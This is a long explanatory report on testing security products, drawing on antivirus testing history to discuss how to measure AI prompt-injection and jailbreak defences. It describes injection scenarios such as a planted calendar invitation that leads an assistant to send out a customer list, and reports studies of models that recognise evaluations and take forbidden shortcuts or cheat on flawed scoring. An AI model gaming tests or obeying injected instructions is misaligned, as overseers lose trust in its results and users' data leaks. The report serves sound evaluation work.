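In an experiment presented in October 2009, a German computer magazine made a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal, which shares files with vendors. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Securelist's *On the way to better testing* describes a larger version that Kaspersky then ran. Kaspersky made 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20. Ten days later, other companies' products flagged all ten files that Kaspersky had falsely detected, with up to 14 companies flagging the same file.

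The result was less clear than the headline figure made it look. ESET, which had not flagged any of the files, pointed out in WeLiveSecurity (2010) that several vendors had flagged only one or two, and that one product had only called them suspicious. Kaspersky acknowledged that some products may have reached the verdict independently, because their general rules flag unusual programs. The ten files that Kaspersky had not falsely flagged could have settled the matter, since rivals that were copying would not have flagged them either, but Kaspersky didn't report the results for those files.

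The Russian vendor Dr.Web told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar experiment. It sent two slightly modified files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at first, and about half of all products did a week later, although Dr.Web itself never had. Both accounts come from companies with a reason to portray their rivals as imitators, but together they make some copying likely.

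Kaspersky blamed cheap tests that used huge numbers of unchecked files. ESET put more blame on the failure to validate samples, which can spoil any kind of test. In a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and Harley of ESET then agreed that false detections could spread between vendors and bias tests, and recommended small sets of properly checked samples.

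The experiment may have had side effects. ESET mentioned a report that at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same tools as Kaspersky's files. In 2015, Reuters quoted anonymous former Kaspersky employees who said the company had gone on to sabotage rivals by tricking their products into flagging harmless files. Its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, denied it. Dr.Web's chief executive doubted that Kaspersky would have attacked its rivals, but was in no position to know.

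A tester could use a safer version of this method on AI filters by adding a few harmless prompts, falsely labelled as attacks, to a public collection. If a filter flagged those prompts but passed similar ones, it would probably have learned the collection's labels. The planted prompts should be nonsense that no customer would send, and the tester should leave them out of the score.

### Learning a file and learning a prompt

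A vendor that adds detection for a genuine malware sample, on the other hand, usually helps its customers. Suppose criminals email a password-stealing program to 10,000 people, and a vendor misses the file in a test and then adds a signature for it. The criminals can send out an altered version, but the signature still blocks the copies already in people's inboxes.

Suppose a jailbreak set contains a prompt that asks for dangerous instructions as part of a stage play, and a developer trains its model to refuse that prompt. Users aren't at risk of receiving the prompt by email, and an attacker can change the stage play to a radio drama. The model gets the same score on the original prompt whether or not it also refuses the radio drama. If it refuses both, the developer has fixed a real weakness, but if it refuses only the stage play, the training has improved little besides the score.

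Indirect prompt injections fall in between. An instruction hidden on a web page stays the same until the attacker edits the page, so a filter that recognises the exact text protects every assistant that visits before then. But editing a sentence takes less work than rebuilding and resending a program.

### Llama 4 and LMArena

AI developers have also submitted versions that the public couldn't get. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place. The announcement mentioned that an "experimental chat version" had earned it. Meta had optimised that version for conversation, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

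LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy as expected and should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena changed its rules and added the public version, which came 32nd. Meta said it experimented with many custom variants and denied training Llama 4 on test sets. Like Qihoo, Meta had disclosed something, but not in a way most readers would notice. LMArena measures which answers people prefer, not security, but a vendor could just as easily submit a custom model to a jailbreak test.

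Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. They argued that a few large companies could try many variants and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even when the variants are equally good. If 27 identical models each receive a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 20 points above the models' true level. LMArena replied that the paper contained errors. It said that it had described its pre-release testing publicly since March 2024, that any developer could use this testing, and that it listed only models available to the public. Scoring the chosen model only on new votes after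 its release removes the 20 points of luck but keeps any real advantage in pleasing voters, whether or not that advantage makes the model more useful.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data. Developers can train on this data, and in the team's experiment, doing so more than doubled a model's win rate on a related benchmark. LMArena objected that this benchmark, which used fixed prompts and an automated judge, was not the arena. The experiment still shows how much a developer can gain from seeing the kind of questions a test will ask.

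### Models that recognise a test

Tencent's scanner recognised a test because somebody had given it a list. An AI model may recognise one without a list, because test scenarios often look artificial and models are trained on text that describes AI tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that in tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

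The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better. To find out, a tester has to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tried this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and these figures cover a single task, so peralice calls the findings very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, which suggests that its low cheating rate on obvious traps is weak evidence of how it behaves on other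 work.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's real purpose raised its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered the rate. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, so a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for example, may ignore a warning it would normally heed.

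These results come from tests of agents' own conduct, and jailbreak or injection tests may give different ones. Still, they show that testers can't assume test awareness always improves a model's score. The precautions that make an injection test safe may also reveal that it is a test, because a mailbox full of invented customers and an address at a made-up company look unrealistic. Testers can make these details more realistic, or run each case with and without an obvious clue that it is a test and report the difference.

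### Checking the product

A tester can guard against a special build by obtaining the product the way a customer does. NSS Labs, for example, bought CrowdStrike's Falcon through a third party. Qihoo had test versions on its own websites, so a download from the vendor isn't always enough. The tester should use the page, region and price plan that most customers use, and record the version number and default settings.

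The tester can then compare fingerprints of the installed files with those from a few customers' computers. If the files match, the tester has the same build as those customers, but the vendor's servers could still treat the tester differently. The tester can check for this by running some of the same cases from an unrelated network and account. A model with downloadable weights is easy to check, because one fingerprint covers the whole file. With an online chatbot, the tester can only compare answers, which vary from run to run, so it takes many runs to distinguish a special version from random variation.

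None of this would expose a vendor that has learned the test cases, because its customers get the same product as the tester. For that, the tester needs a held-out set, which is a group of cases kept from the developers. Suppose an attack succeeds in 2 of 200 public cases and 30 of 200 held-out ones. The attack success rates are 1% and 15%, a gap of 14 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

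√(0.01 × 0.99 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 19. This formula is rough when one of the counts is as small as 2, but a method better suited to small counts gives almost the same answer, 9 to 20. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. The interval would be wider if many of the cases were rewordings of the same few attacks.

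But the held-out cases may be harder. Suppose the product has never seen either set, stops every simple attack, and lets through 20% of advanced ones. If the public set contains 10 advanced attacks and the held-out set contains 150, the product will let through about 2 from the first and 30 from the second. The gap is the same 14 points, without any tuning. This could easily happen if the public cases are two years old and the tester wrote the held-out ones last month.

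The best way to avoid this is to write all 400 cases together and choose at random which 200 to publish. Rewordings of the same attack should go in the same set, or the published cases will reveal some of the held-out ones.

If the public set already exists, the tester can run both sets on a comparison model that was finished before the public cases came out. Suppose attacks on that model succeed in 20 of the 200 public cases and 28 of the 200 held-out ones. This gap of 4 points can't come from learning the public cases, so the held-out set is probably a little harder. Subtracting it from the tested model's gap leaves 10 points, but the 95% interval, treating the four results as independent, now runs from about 2 to 18. The correction also assumes that the harder cases affect both models equally, and they may not.

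Testers can also reword each public case and confirm that the new version still works on an undefended model. If the product stops the originals but not the reworded versions, it probably relies on the original wording. Rewording takes less work than writing 200 new attacks, but it won't show whether the product can stop a different kind of attack.

A developer may have trained on published prompts by accident, so a gap doesn't prove intent, and the tester can report both success rates without accusing anyone of cheating. A vendor can also cheat without producing a gap. The product that Qihoo submitted might have scored equally well on public and secret samples, because Bitdefender's engine did detect more malware. Testers could have exposed the switch only by comparing the submitted product with the customers' version.

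## Deciding what counts as protection

An antivirus product may recognise a malware file on the disk, block it when it starts to run, or undo its changes afterwards. An AI protection product has even more chances to act, and the model it protects may refuse the attack by itself. A tester has to decide which of these outcomes to credit to the product, and that decision can affect the ranking.

### Scanning files or running them

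AV-TEST's *Testing of Dynamic Detection* (2007) describes traditional antivirus tests as counting how many samples a scanner detected, without necessarily running any of them. Scanning took few resources, and another tester could repeat it. Antivirus specialists called this static testing, whereas in AI security a static test is one whose attacks are fixed in advance.

Testing without running the malware suited products that relied on signatures. But signatures for new malware arrive late, as Morgenstern and Marx (2007) pointed out in *Testing of “Dynamic Detection”*, so vendors added behaviour monitoring. Such monitoring works only if the malware runs, so it can't improve a product's score in a test that never runs any.

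AMTSO, the testing association, adopted its *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016) in October 2008. Dynamic testing means exposing a computer to live malware, and the document offers four ways to judge the result. Suppose two products face a program that steals passwords. Product A lets it run for ten seconds, then raises an alarm and removes every trace, but by then the criminals have the password. Product B quietly disables the program before it can send anything but leaves its inactive files on the disk.

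| Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: did the product report anything? | Yes | No |
| Removal: is the computer clean? | Yes | No |
| Persistence: is the malware inactive after a restart? | Yes | Yes |
| Damage: is the password safe? | No | Yes |

Product A passes three of the four measures and product B passes two, but only A's user has lost a password. AMTSO left the choice of measure to testers. It did not make damage the standard, because testers often find damage hard to establish.

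Dynamic tests take so long to run on each sample that a tester can use only a few, according to Virus Bulletin's *Repercussions of dynamic testing* (2008). The results are also hard to repeat, as they are in other tests that use live threats. Some malware hides part of its behaviour on a virtual machine, so AMTSO recommended real computers, which are harder to automate. The malware may also need an internet connection, through which it could attack other people. Testers can block most kinds of traffic or simulate the internet with fake replies, but either makes the test less realistic. In *AMTSOlutely fabulous*, Harley (2010) wrote that the cost and difficulty often deterred even testers who knew they ought to change their methods.

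Running the samples that a product fails to detect can reverse a ranking. In September 2025, AV-Comparatives tested 19 products on 9,995 samples. Malwarebytes' online scan detected 98.8% of them and Microsoft's detected 97.9%. The laboratory then ran the samples each product had missed. Twelve of those missed by Malwarebytes infected the computer, while none of those missed by Microsoft did. Both products had almost the same number of false positives, so Microsoft's lead did not come from flagging more harmless files.

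### Testing the whole product

A tester could also examine each layer of a product separately and combine the results. AMTSO's *Whole-Product Testing Guidelines* (2016), which date from May 2010, call this sum-of-the-parts testing and advise against relying on it.

Suppose that, alone, a web filter stops 60% of attacks, a file scanner 70% and behaviour monitoring 50%. If the three layers fail independently, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% of attacks get past all of them. If the scanner already catches everything that the other two catch, 30% get through. If the other two catch everything that the scanner misses, no attacks get through. The separate scores are consistent with all three cases, so the tester has to run the layers together to find out how many attacks they stop.

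AMTSO recommends using the most common settings, such as the defaults, and comparing what a threat does to the computer with and without the product. Malware that spreads by email should arrive by email in the test, since a product may block it at that stage. Testers should also check the computer themselves, because a product's logs can be incomplete or wrong.

A product's protection score depends partly on how the tester answers its pop-up questions. Suppose a product blocks 50 of 100 attacks, asks the user what to do about 40 and misses 10. It scores 90% if the tester always chooses the safest answer and 50% if the tester always chooses the worst. AV-Comparatives gives half a point for each attack the product asks about, which makes the score 70%. A product that asks about everything would score 100% under the safest-answer policy, even though its users would soon stop reading the questions.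 AMTSO accepts different policies as long as the tester states the policy, applies it to harmless files too, and reports how often each product asked.

### Products with their layers switched off

The 2010 guidelines were partly a response to tests that had disabled some of a product's functions (Prince, 2010, *AV Testing Body Approves New Guidelines for Anti-Malware Products*). The practice returned a few years later, when newer vendors began selling "next-generation" products as a replacement for traditional antivirus.

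In 2016, one of these vendors, Cylance, ran public demonstrations of its product against three rivals, using 100 recent viruses and 100 mutated ones. Harley quotes a complaint by the vendor Sophos that the demonstrations disabled "key (and default) protection settings" in the other products. Sophos added that several vendors had reported similar treatment, in some cases with everything turned off except hash lookups, which compare a file's fingerprint with those of known malware. Changing a file changes its fingerprint, so a product with only hash lookups on could miss all 100 mutated viruses, however good its disabled protections were.

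Some next-generation vendors also used VirusTotal reports as evidence that rival products missed new malware. But VirusTotal doesn't necessarily run every layer of the products it includes. Some of the same vendors said their own technology was too advanced for independent testers to compare with older products. Harley replied that, in that case, a vendor's own demonstration couldn't compare them accurately either. The newer vendors had a better argument about samples, since tests based on shared collections favour companies that already have the files.

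A tester may have a good reason to switch layers off, such as studying one technique, but the result then applies to that technique and not to the product. Layers can also be left off by mistake, as when NSS Labs tested CrowdStrike's Falcon without its prevention features properly enabled.

AI testers can easily repeat the VirusTotal error. A tester might send a list of malicious prompts to each product's input filter and count how many it flags. A product that lets the prompts through but blocks the resulting bank transfers would score zero. In its June 2026 draft on agentic products, AMTSO wants testers to follow the attack from start to finish wherever possible and to give credit for effective protection at any point. It also wants products that give users equal protection to score equally, whether they operate inside the agent, on the user's computer or between the agent and its model.

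### Six possible outcomes

AMTSO divides the results of an attack on an agent into six categories. They are easiest to follow with the earlier example, in which an office assistant reads a planted calendar invitation with instructions to send a customer list to an outside address.

| Outcome | In the example |
|---|---|
| Prevented | The product blocks the message, and the list stays where it is |
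| Detected but not prevented | The product raises an alert, but the list goes out |
| Model refusal | The model declines to send the list, without any help from the product |
| Model recognition | The model remarks that the invitation looks suspicious, but the list goes out and the product does nothing |
| Missed or successful attack | The list goes out and the product does nothing |
| Inconclusive | The tester can't establish what happened, for example because the logs contradict each other |

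If an antivirus product raises an alarm a second after stolen data has left the computer, it has detected the theft but not prevented it. The product can often delete the malware and repair the computer's settings, but nobody can recall the data from the attacker's server.

Model recognition helps the user no more than a miss does. The separate category is still useful because someone reading the log might mistake the model's remark for an alert from the product.

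In one common case, the product logs the invitation as suspicious but takes no action, and the model then refuses. The label "detected but not prevented" would be wrong because the harmful action never happened, and "model refusal" would leave out the alert. A tester can avoid this problem by recording for every run whether the harm occurred, whether the product intervened, and whether it raised an alert.

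Prevention can also mean asking the user to approve an action, which brings back the pop-up problem. AMTSO wants testers to report automatic blocking separately from user approval, and to note whether the question gives a reasonable person enough information to decide. "Allow the assistant to send an email?" is little help to someone who has just asked it to answer their email. A much better question is "Send 4,000 customer records to an address you have never used?"

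The way a tester counts inconclusive runs can noticeably change a score. If a product prevents 80 of 100 attacks, misses 10, and has 10 inconclusive runs, its prevention rate is 89% when the tester drops the inconclusive runs and 80% when the tester counts them as failures. Dropping them could reward a product for poor logging. The tester should report how many runs were inconclusive and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the product, such as whether the list arrived at the address the tester controls.

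### Credit for a model's refusal

Under AMTSO's rule, a protection product earns no credit when the model itself refuses, so a vendor cannot raise its score by testing with a cautious model.

Someone buying the whole system might object that this makes no difference to them. They want to know whether their customer list will leak, and they don't care which company's software stops it. The 2010 guidelines seem to support them, since AMTSO said there that testers could usually treat a product as a "black box" and ignore which of its features had blocked a threat.

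But the layers of an antivirus product come from one vendor in one package. The model behind an agent often comes from another company, which may update it without telling the protection vendor, and the buyer may replace it with a cheaper one. Suppose a product stops 40 of 100 attacks whichever model the agent uses. With a cautious model that refuses 50 of the remaining 60, 10 attacks succeed, but with a more compliant model that refuses only 5, 55 succeed.

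The buyer's objection is stronger when one company sells the agent, the model and the protection together. The customer is then buying the whole system, so its attack success rate is the most useful figure. The report still has to name the model version, since the figure may not hold for the next version.

Another problem with giving credit only for the product's interventions is that a product that acts early can get credit for blocking attacks that the model would have refused anyway. Suppose the undefended model obeys an injection in half of all runs, and a tester runs 100 attacks against each of two products. The first product is an input filter. It removes 60 attacks before the model reads them, and the model refuses half of the other 40. The second is an action checker, which acts only after the model has decided what to do. It therefore checks only the 50 attacks that the model obeys,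 and it blocks 35 of them.

| | No product | Input filter | Action checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the product stops | – | 60 | 35 |
| Attacks the model refuses | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Attacks that succeed | 50 | 20 | 15 |

The filter gets almost twice as much credit, but the action checker leaves the user safer. Comparing the harm with and without each product ranks them correctly, showing that the filter prevents 30 successful attacks and the checker prevents 35. The 2010 guidelines already recommended this comparison.

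### SecureIQLab's scoring

Some laboratories combine prevention and detection into one number, as SecureIQLab does in its 2026 method for testing AI security products. AMTSO's test register entry, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), lists a start date of 4 April and a publication date of 20 July.

| What the product does | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocks the attack and logs it | 100% |
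| Blocks the attack without a useful log | 75% |
| Logs the attack but lets it proceed | 25% |
| Neither blocks nor logs it | 0% |

Logs deserve some credit. If a company learns that somebody has tried to steal its data through the assistant, it can suspend the account, warn other staff and look for earlier attempts. But the scale can put a less protective product first. A product that silently blocks every attack scores 75%. One that blocks and logs 70% of attacks, and only logs the other 30%, scores

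0.70 × 100% + 0.30 × 25% = 77.5%.

The second product scores higher, even though it lets almost a third of the attacks proceed and the first stops them all. The two would tie if the second blocked exactly two thirds. The scale also gives the same score, 25%, to a product that logs every attack but blocks none and to one that silently blocks a third of attacks and misses the rest.

SecureIQLab weights its scores by risk and relevance to businesses, so an actual ranking may differ from this simple sum. But weighting can't remove the trade-off within a single type of attack. Also, none of the four outcomes clearly covers an attack that the product misses and the model refuses. Under a strict reading, the product scores 0%, which is fair to the product but doesn't show the buyer that the model refused.

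Whether logging an attack deserves a quarter of the credit for blocking it depends on the buyer. A bank with staff watching alerts all night might stop a slow attack after the first warning, but a family with a shopping assistant probably won't read the log. Even the bank would gain little from an alert after an irreversible action, such as sending out a password. Testers can avoid the argument by publishing both figures. The first product would be listed as 100% blocked and 0% logged, and the second as 70% blocked and 100% logged. AMTSO's draft similarly asks testers to count detection without prevention separately.

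### False positives and rare attacks

A product that stops every attack can still get a lower award because of false positives. In AV-Comparatives' September 2025 test, McAfee stopped all 9,995 samples but got the lowest award level because of its 46 false positives.

False positives matter even more when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests to a company's assistant is an attack, and a product detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. In a million requests there are 100 attacks, and the product catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate requests. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real.

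| False positive rate | False alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

Raising detection from 99% to 100% would catch one more attack and leave the share of alarms that are real at about 1%. Reducing false positives helps far more. If an employee spends one minute on each alarm, the product in the first row creates 168 hours of work per million requests, nearly all of it spent on false alarms. The employee will probably start dismissing alarms without reading them.

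The same product would look excellent in a test with 500 attacks and 500 legitimate requests. It would raise 495 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real. The result differs only because the proportion of attacks has changed. Testers should therefore publish the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately so that buyers can apply them to their own traffic.

Agents make the problem worse because one task can involve many checks. If a product checks 20 actions per task and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly stopping each, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰).

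The choice of legitimate requests also affects the measured false positive rate. AMTSO recommends testing with authorised work that resembles an attack, such as an analyst's bulk export to an approved destination. SecureIQLab has eight scenarios of this kind, including training material that discusses jailbreaks, 16-digit numbers that aren't payment cards, and requests to summarise long contracts. These cases expose mistakes efficiently, but products will flag them more often than ordinary requests. Suppose a product flags 10% of the lookalikes and 0.05% of other legitimate requests. If lookalikes make up 1% of a company's legitimate traffic, the overall false positive rate is about 0.15%. A buyer who mistook the 10% figure for the overall rate would reject a fairly good product.

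### Errors by automated graders

Testers who use a language model to judge whether a jailbreak worked need to know how often that model is wrong. JailbreakBench compared several automated graders with human experts in 2024, and the best agreed with the experts about 90% of the time. Models have since improved, but jailbreaks and answers have also changed, so testers need to measure the grader's error rate on the material in their own test.

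A 10% grading error rate distorts scores most when few attacks succeed. Suppose a grader misses 10% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 10% of failed ones as successes. If 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the grader finds 18 of them and adds 98 false successes, so it reports an attack success rate of 11.6% when the true rate is 2%. For a second product with a true rate of 4%, it reports 13.2%. The published scores look almost the same, even though half as many attacks succeed against the first product.

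If the tester knows both error rates, a formula can correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false success rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false success rate)

For the first product, this gives (0.116 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 2%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the grader's assumed false success rate. If the tester assumes 10% and the rate is really 11%, the formula gives 3.2% instead of 2%.

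It is safer to have people read every answer that the grader marks as a success, as Nasr and colleagues did in their study of adaptive attacks. In this example, they would read 116 answers and remove the 98 errors. Two successful attacks would remain among the 884 answers marked as failures. A random sample of 100 of those would have about a 79% chance of missing both, but it would still show whether the grader was missing successes in large numbers.

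Replacing the grader with a simple text search, as Deep and colleagues did, doesn't remove the problem, because the search can miss altered wording.

### How much a small test can prove

Whole-product tests are more realistic than scans but usually smaller, so luck affects their results more. In Harley's example of a ten-sample test, a product that misses one sample looks 10% worse than a product that misses none.

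A perfect score is uncertain too. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that 300 independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a perfect score on 300 attacks can't rule out a success rate of up to about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper limit. Even with a perfect score, a company whose assistant receives 10,000 attacks a year could suffer about 100 successful ones.

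The trials also have to be independent. If the tester ran 30 attacks ten times each, and every attack either always works or never does, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 10%.

Because models vary, testers do need to repeat runs, and SecureIQLab runs every test case several times. But repeating a few attacks is a poor substitute for having more of them. With *m* different attacks and *k* runs of each, the standard error of the average success rate is

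√(B/m + W/(mk))

where B measures how much the attacks differ from one another and W how much the results of one attack vary between runs. Suppose one attack in five works half the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is 10%, B is 0.04 and W is 0.05.

| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks, 1 run each | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 attacks, 10 runs each | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
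| 1,000 attacks, 1 run each | 1,000 | 0.9 points |

For the same number of runs, the third test is more than twice as precise as the second. The second is better for identifying attacks that work only some of the time, so a tester might run everything once or twice and repeat a random selection more times.

A small difference between products may be due to chance. Suppose 10 of 200 attacks succeed against one product and 16 of the same 200 succeed against another. Seven attacks succeed against both, so they don't help to separate the two. Of the other 12 successes, three are against the first product and nine against the second. If the products were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. This evidence is too weak to rank one above the other, so it would be better to put them in the same group, as AV-Comparatives does with products whose protection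 rates are close.

Low false positive rates are the hardest to establish. Under the same rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials, a tester would need to run about 30,000 legitimate requests without a false alarm to show that a product flags fewer than 1 in 10,000.

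## Handling access, notice and disputed results

A laboratory must obtain a product to test it and may need the vendor's help to set it up correctly. Vendors that can refuse access can keep bad results from appearing, but a laboratory that shuts vendors out may publish wrong results. Both problems arose when the security company CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs.

### CrowdStrike v. NSS Labs

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, which protects company computers with help from CrowdStrike's servers. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's opinion in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* (2017), CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs in April 2016 to test Falcon privately. CrowdStrike considered the tests inaccurate, and NSS Labs ran more to address its complaints. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that one complaint concerned legitimate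 software, such as Skype, that came up as malicious. While the companies were discussing a third round, NSS Labs said it also planned to include Falcon in a public test.

CrowdStrike declined to take part in NSS Labs' test. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2* reports NSS Labs' position that any product good enough to sell is good enough to test, whatever its vendor wants. NSS Labs tried to buy CrowdStrike's Falcon, but CrowdStrike blocked the purchase. NSS Labs then got the software through another company, Constellation, which had a contract with CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's standard terms forbade customers to let third parties use the product, and forbade "any competitive analysis". Before the test was over, CrowdStrike disconnected the laboratory's copy of Falcon from its servers.

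On 10 February 2017 CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs and asked the court to stop it from presenting the results at the RSA Conference, a large security trade event that opened four days later. The court refused.

CrowdStrike first claimed that NSS Labs had broken the private testing contract, which barred it from using confidential information from the private tests in a public one. The court wasn't convinced. It thought NSS Labs might have broken a different term by failing to return or destroy its first copy of Falcon, but money could compensate for that, and it was unrelated to the public report. CrowdStrike's second claim was that NSS Labs had induced Constellation to break its contract. The court found no evidence that NSS Labs knew that contract's terms, and added that any breach had already happened, so the court could no longer prevent it. CrowdStrike also claimed that NSS Labs had misappropriated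 trade secrets. The judge read the report and found no trade secrets in it, since NSS Labs had only measured how Falcon responded to attacks.

The court then weighed the harm to each side. CrowdStrike could answer a bad report in public. NSS Labs would find it hard to stay in business if any vendor that questioned its methods could block publication, and nobody would want the results once newer products had come out. To show how much the public gains from such information, the court also cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, an American law that voids standard contract terms restricting people's assessments of a product.

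This was a preliminary ruling based on limited evidence. The court described the data as "likely true" but had no means of checking the test. It did not decide whether CrowdStrike could enforce its ban on competitive analysis.

NSS Labs published the report. Falcon scored 74.17% and received a "caution" rating, while three other new-style products scored above 99%. NSS Labs said it had not counted the unfinished parts of the test as failures, and that Falcon had missed attacks before CrowdStrike disconnected it.

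CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled in May 2019, and NSS Labs retracted the result and apologised. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* quotes NSS Labs' statement that the test was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". The settlement is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how freely NSS Labs chose those words. The retraction also doesn't show what Falcon would have scored with those features on.

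If CrowdStrike had had a veto, it would have blocked publication, and so would vendors whose products really were weak. But the result that the court allowed to be published was wrong, and it stood for 27 months. The court expected public debate to correct any errors, but although both sides published blog posts, buyers had no way to tell who was right. CrowdStrike made matters worse by cutting off access to the product, which is one reason the test was incomplete. If someone from CrowdStrike had checked the settings before the test began, they would probably have found the problem in an afternoon. Vendors can have the right to check settings before a test without having the right to stop publication.

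### The AMTSO protocol

In 2018, NSS Labs brought an antitrust suit over AMTSO's rules for running a test. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) is version 1.2 of the rules, and laboratories now use version 1.3, which keeps the main stages. A test of eight business and consumer products by the laboratory MRG Effitas in the second quarter of 2026 illustrates roughly how the rules work. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) gives most of the dates for this test, and the date of the compliance report comes from a newsletter that AMTSO (2026) sent out on 4 September.

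| Step | What happens | MRG Effitas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | The tester posts a test plan or sends it to all the vendors at about the same time | 20 May |
| First comments | Vendors can object to the plan or explain why they are staying at a distance | From 20 May |
| Test | The tester runs the products, and some vendors may check their settings | From 26 May |
| Results and second comments | The tester publishes, and some vendors may comment on their results | 24 August to 1 September |
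| Compliance report | AMTSO states whether the tester followed the protocol | 31 August, revised 1 September |

The test plan must cover the purpose of the test, the types of threat, the product settings, the scoring, where the samples come from and how the tester will check them. It must also set out what evidence vendors will get and whether they can dispute results. A vendor may ask to be left out, but the tester doesn't have to agree unless the plan allows opting out.

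Each vendor in the test then chooses whether to become what AMTSO calls a Participant. The tester can't charge extra for this. A Participant may check its product's configuration and comment publicly on its results, and the tester may post one reply to each comment. In return, the Participant must disclose any important difference between the tested version and the one customers get, as well as any feature that treats files differently because of names testers are known to use. Those two rules cover what Qihoo and Tencent did in 2015. But a Participant can mark a disclosure as confidential, so the tester may learn of a special build without readers being told.

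All other vendors in the test are "Included" and can comment only on their reasons for not becoming Participants. Most vendors seem content with that. In the MRG Effitas test, two of the eight vendors were Participants. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* lists one Participant among 12 vendors in a test of web application firewalls, and its *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application Firewall V4.0 Test Q1 2025* lists one among 20 in another. These three tests aren't a representative sample, and a laboratory may let Included vendors check their settings anyway. Still, 36 of the 40 vendors didn't become Participants, so Participants' rights can't be the main safeguard against configuration errors.

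AMTSO therefore gives the tester some of the responsibility. It considers results from a misconfigured product unfair unless the test plan provided for that configuration. If something is plainly wrong, such as a product's detection falling from 90% to 0% in a month, the tester must try to contact the vendor before calling the product defective. Falcon's 74% might not have triggered this rule, because a mediocre product could also score that low.

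The protocol gives testers little help against a vendor that cuts off its product during a test, as CrowdStrike did. The tester can withdraw the vendor's Participant status, which removes only its right to comment and to check its settings. AMTSO also offers arbitration and promises to advocate for testers' access to products, but it can't force a vendor to keep a server connection open.

### What compliance certifies

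A compliance report means that the tester gave notice, published a plan, treated vendors equally and made the required disclosures. AMTSO says that its standard does not assure the accuracy of the results. In principle, a tester could announce a crude method for checking samples, follow it exactly, and still comply. AMTSO can attach a critical comment if a test departs from its guidelines on good practice, so readers should check the comments as well as the verdict. Compliance applies only to individual public tests, so it is meaningless to call a laboratory "AMTSO-compliant".

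Testers may charge for an early look at results, for evidence and for handling disputes. They then have to state prominently in the report if some vendors had no access to the dispute process. Corrections can change a ranking. Suppose two products each let through 10 of 200 attacks, and the tester wrongly records six extra failures for each. If only the first vendor pays to dispute its results and gets the six removed, its product has a reported failure rate of 5%, while the other product's is 8%. Even if the report accurately notes that the second vendor took no part in disputes, readers can't tell from this that the products performed equally well.

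Even free disputes are biased, because vendors look for errors that hurt them and have no reason to report errors in their favour. If the tester had also wrongly credited each product with six blocks, the original failure rates would have been correct by chance, and a successful dispute would have made the first product look better than it was. Checking a random sample of recorded blocks would expose these errors.

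### SecureIQLab's AI security test

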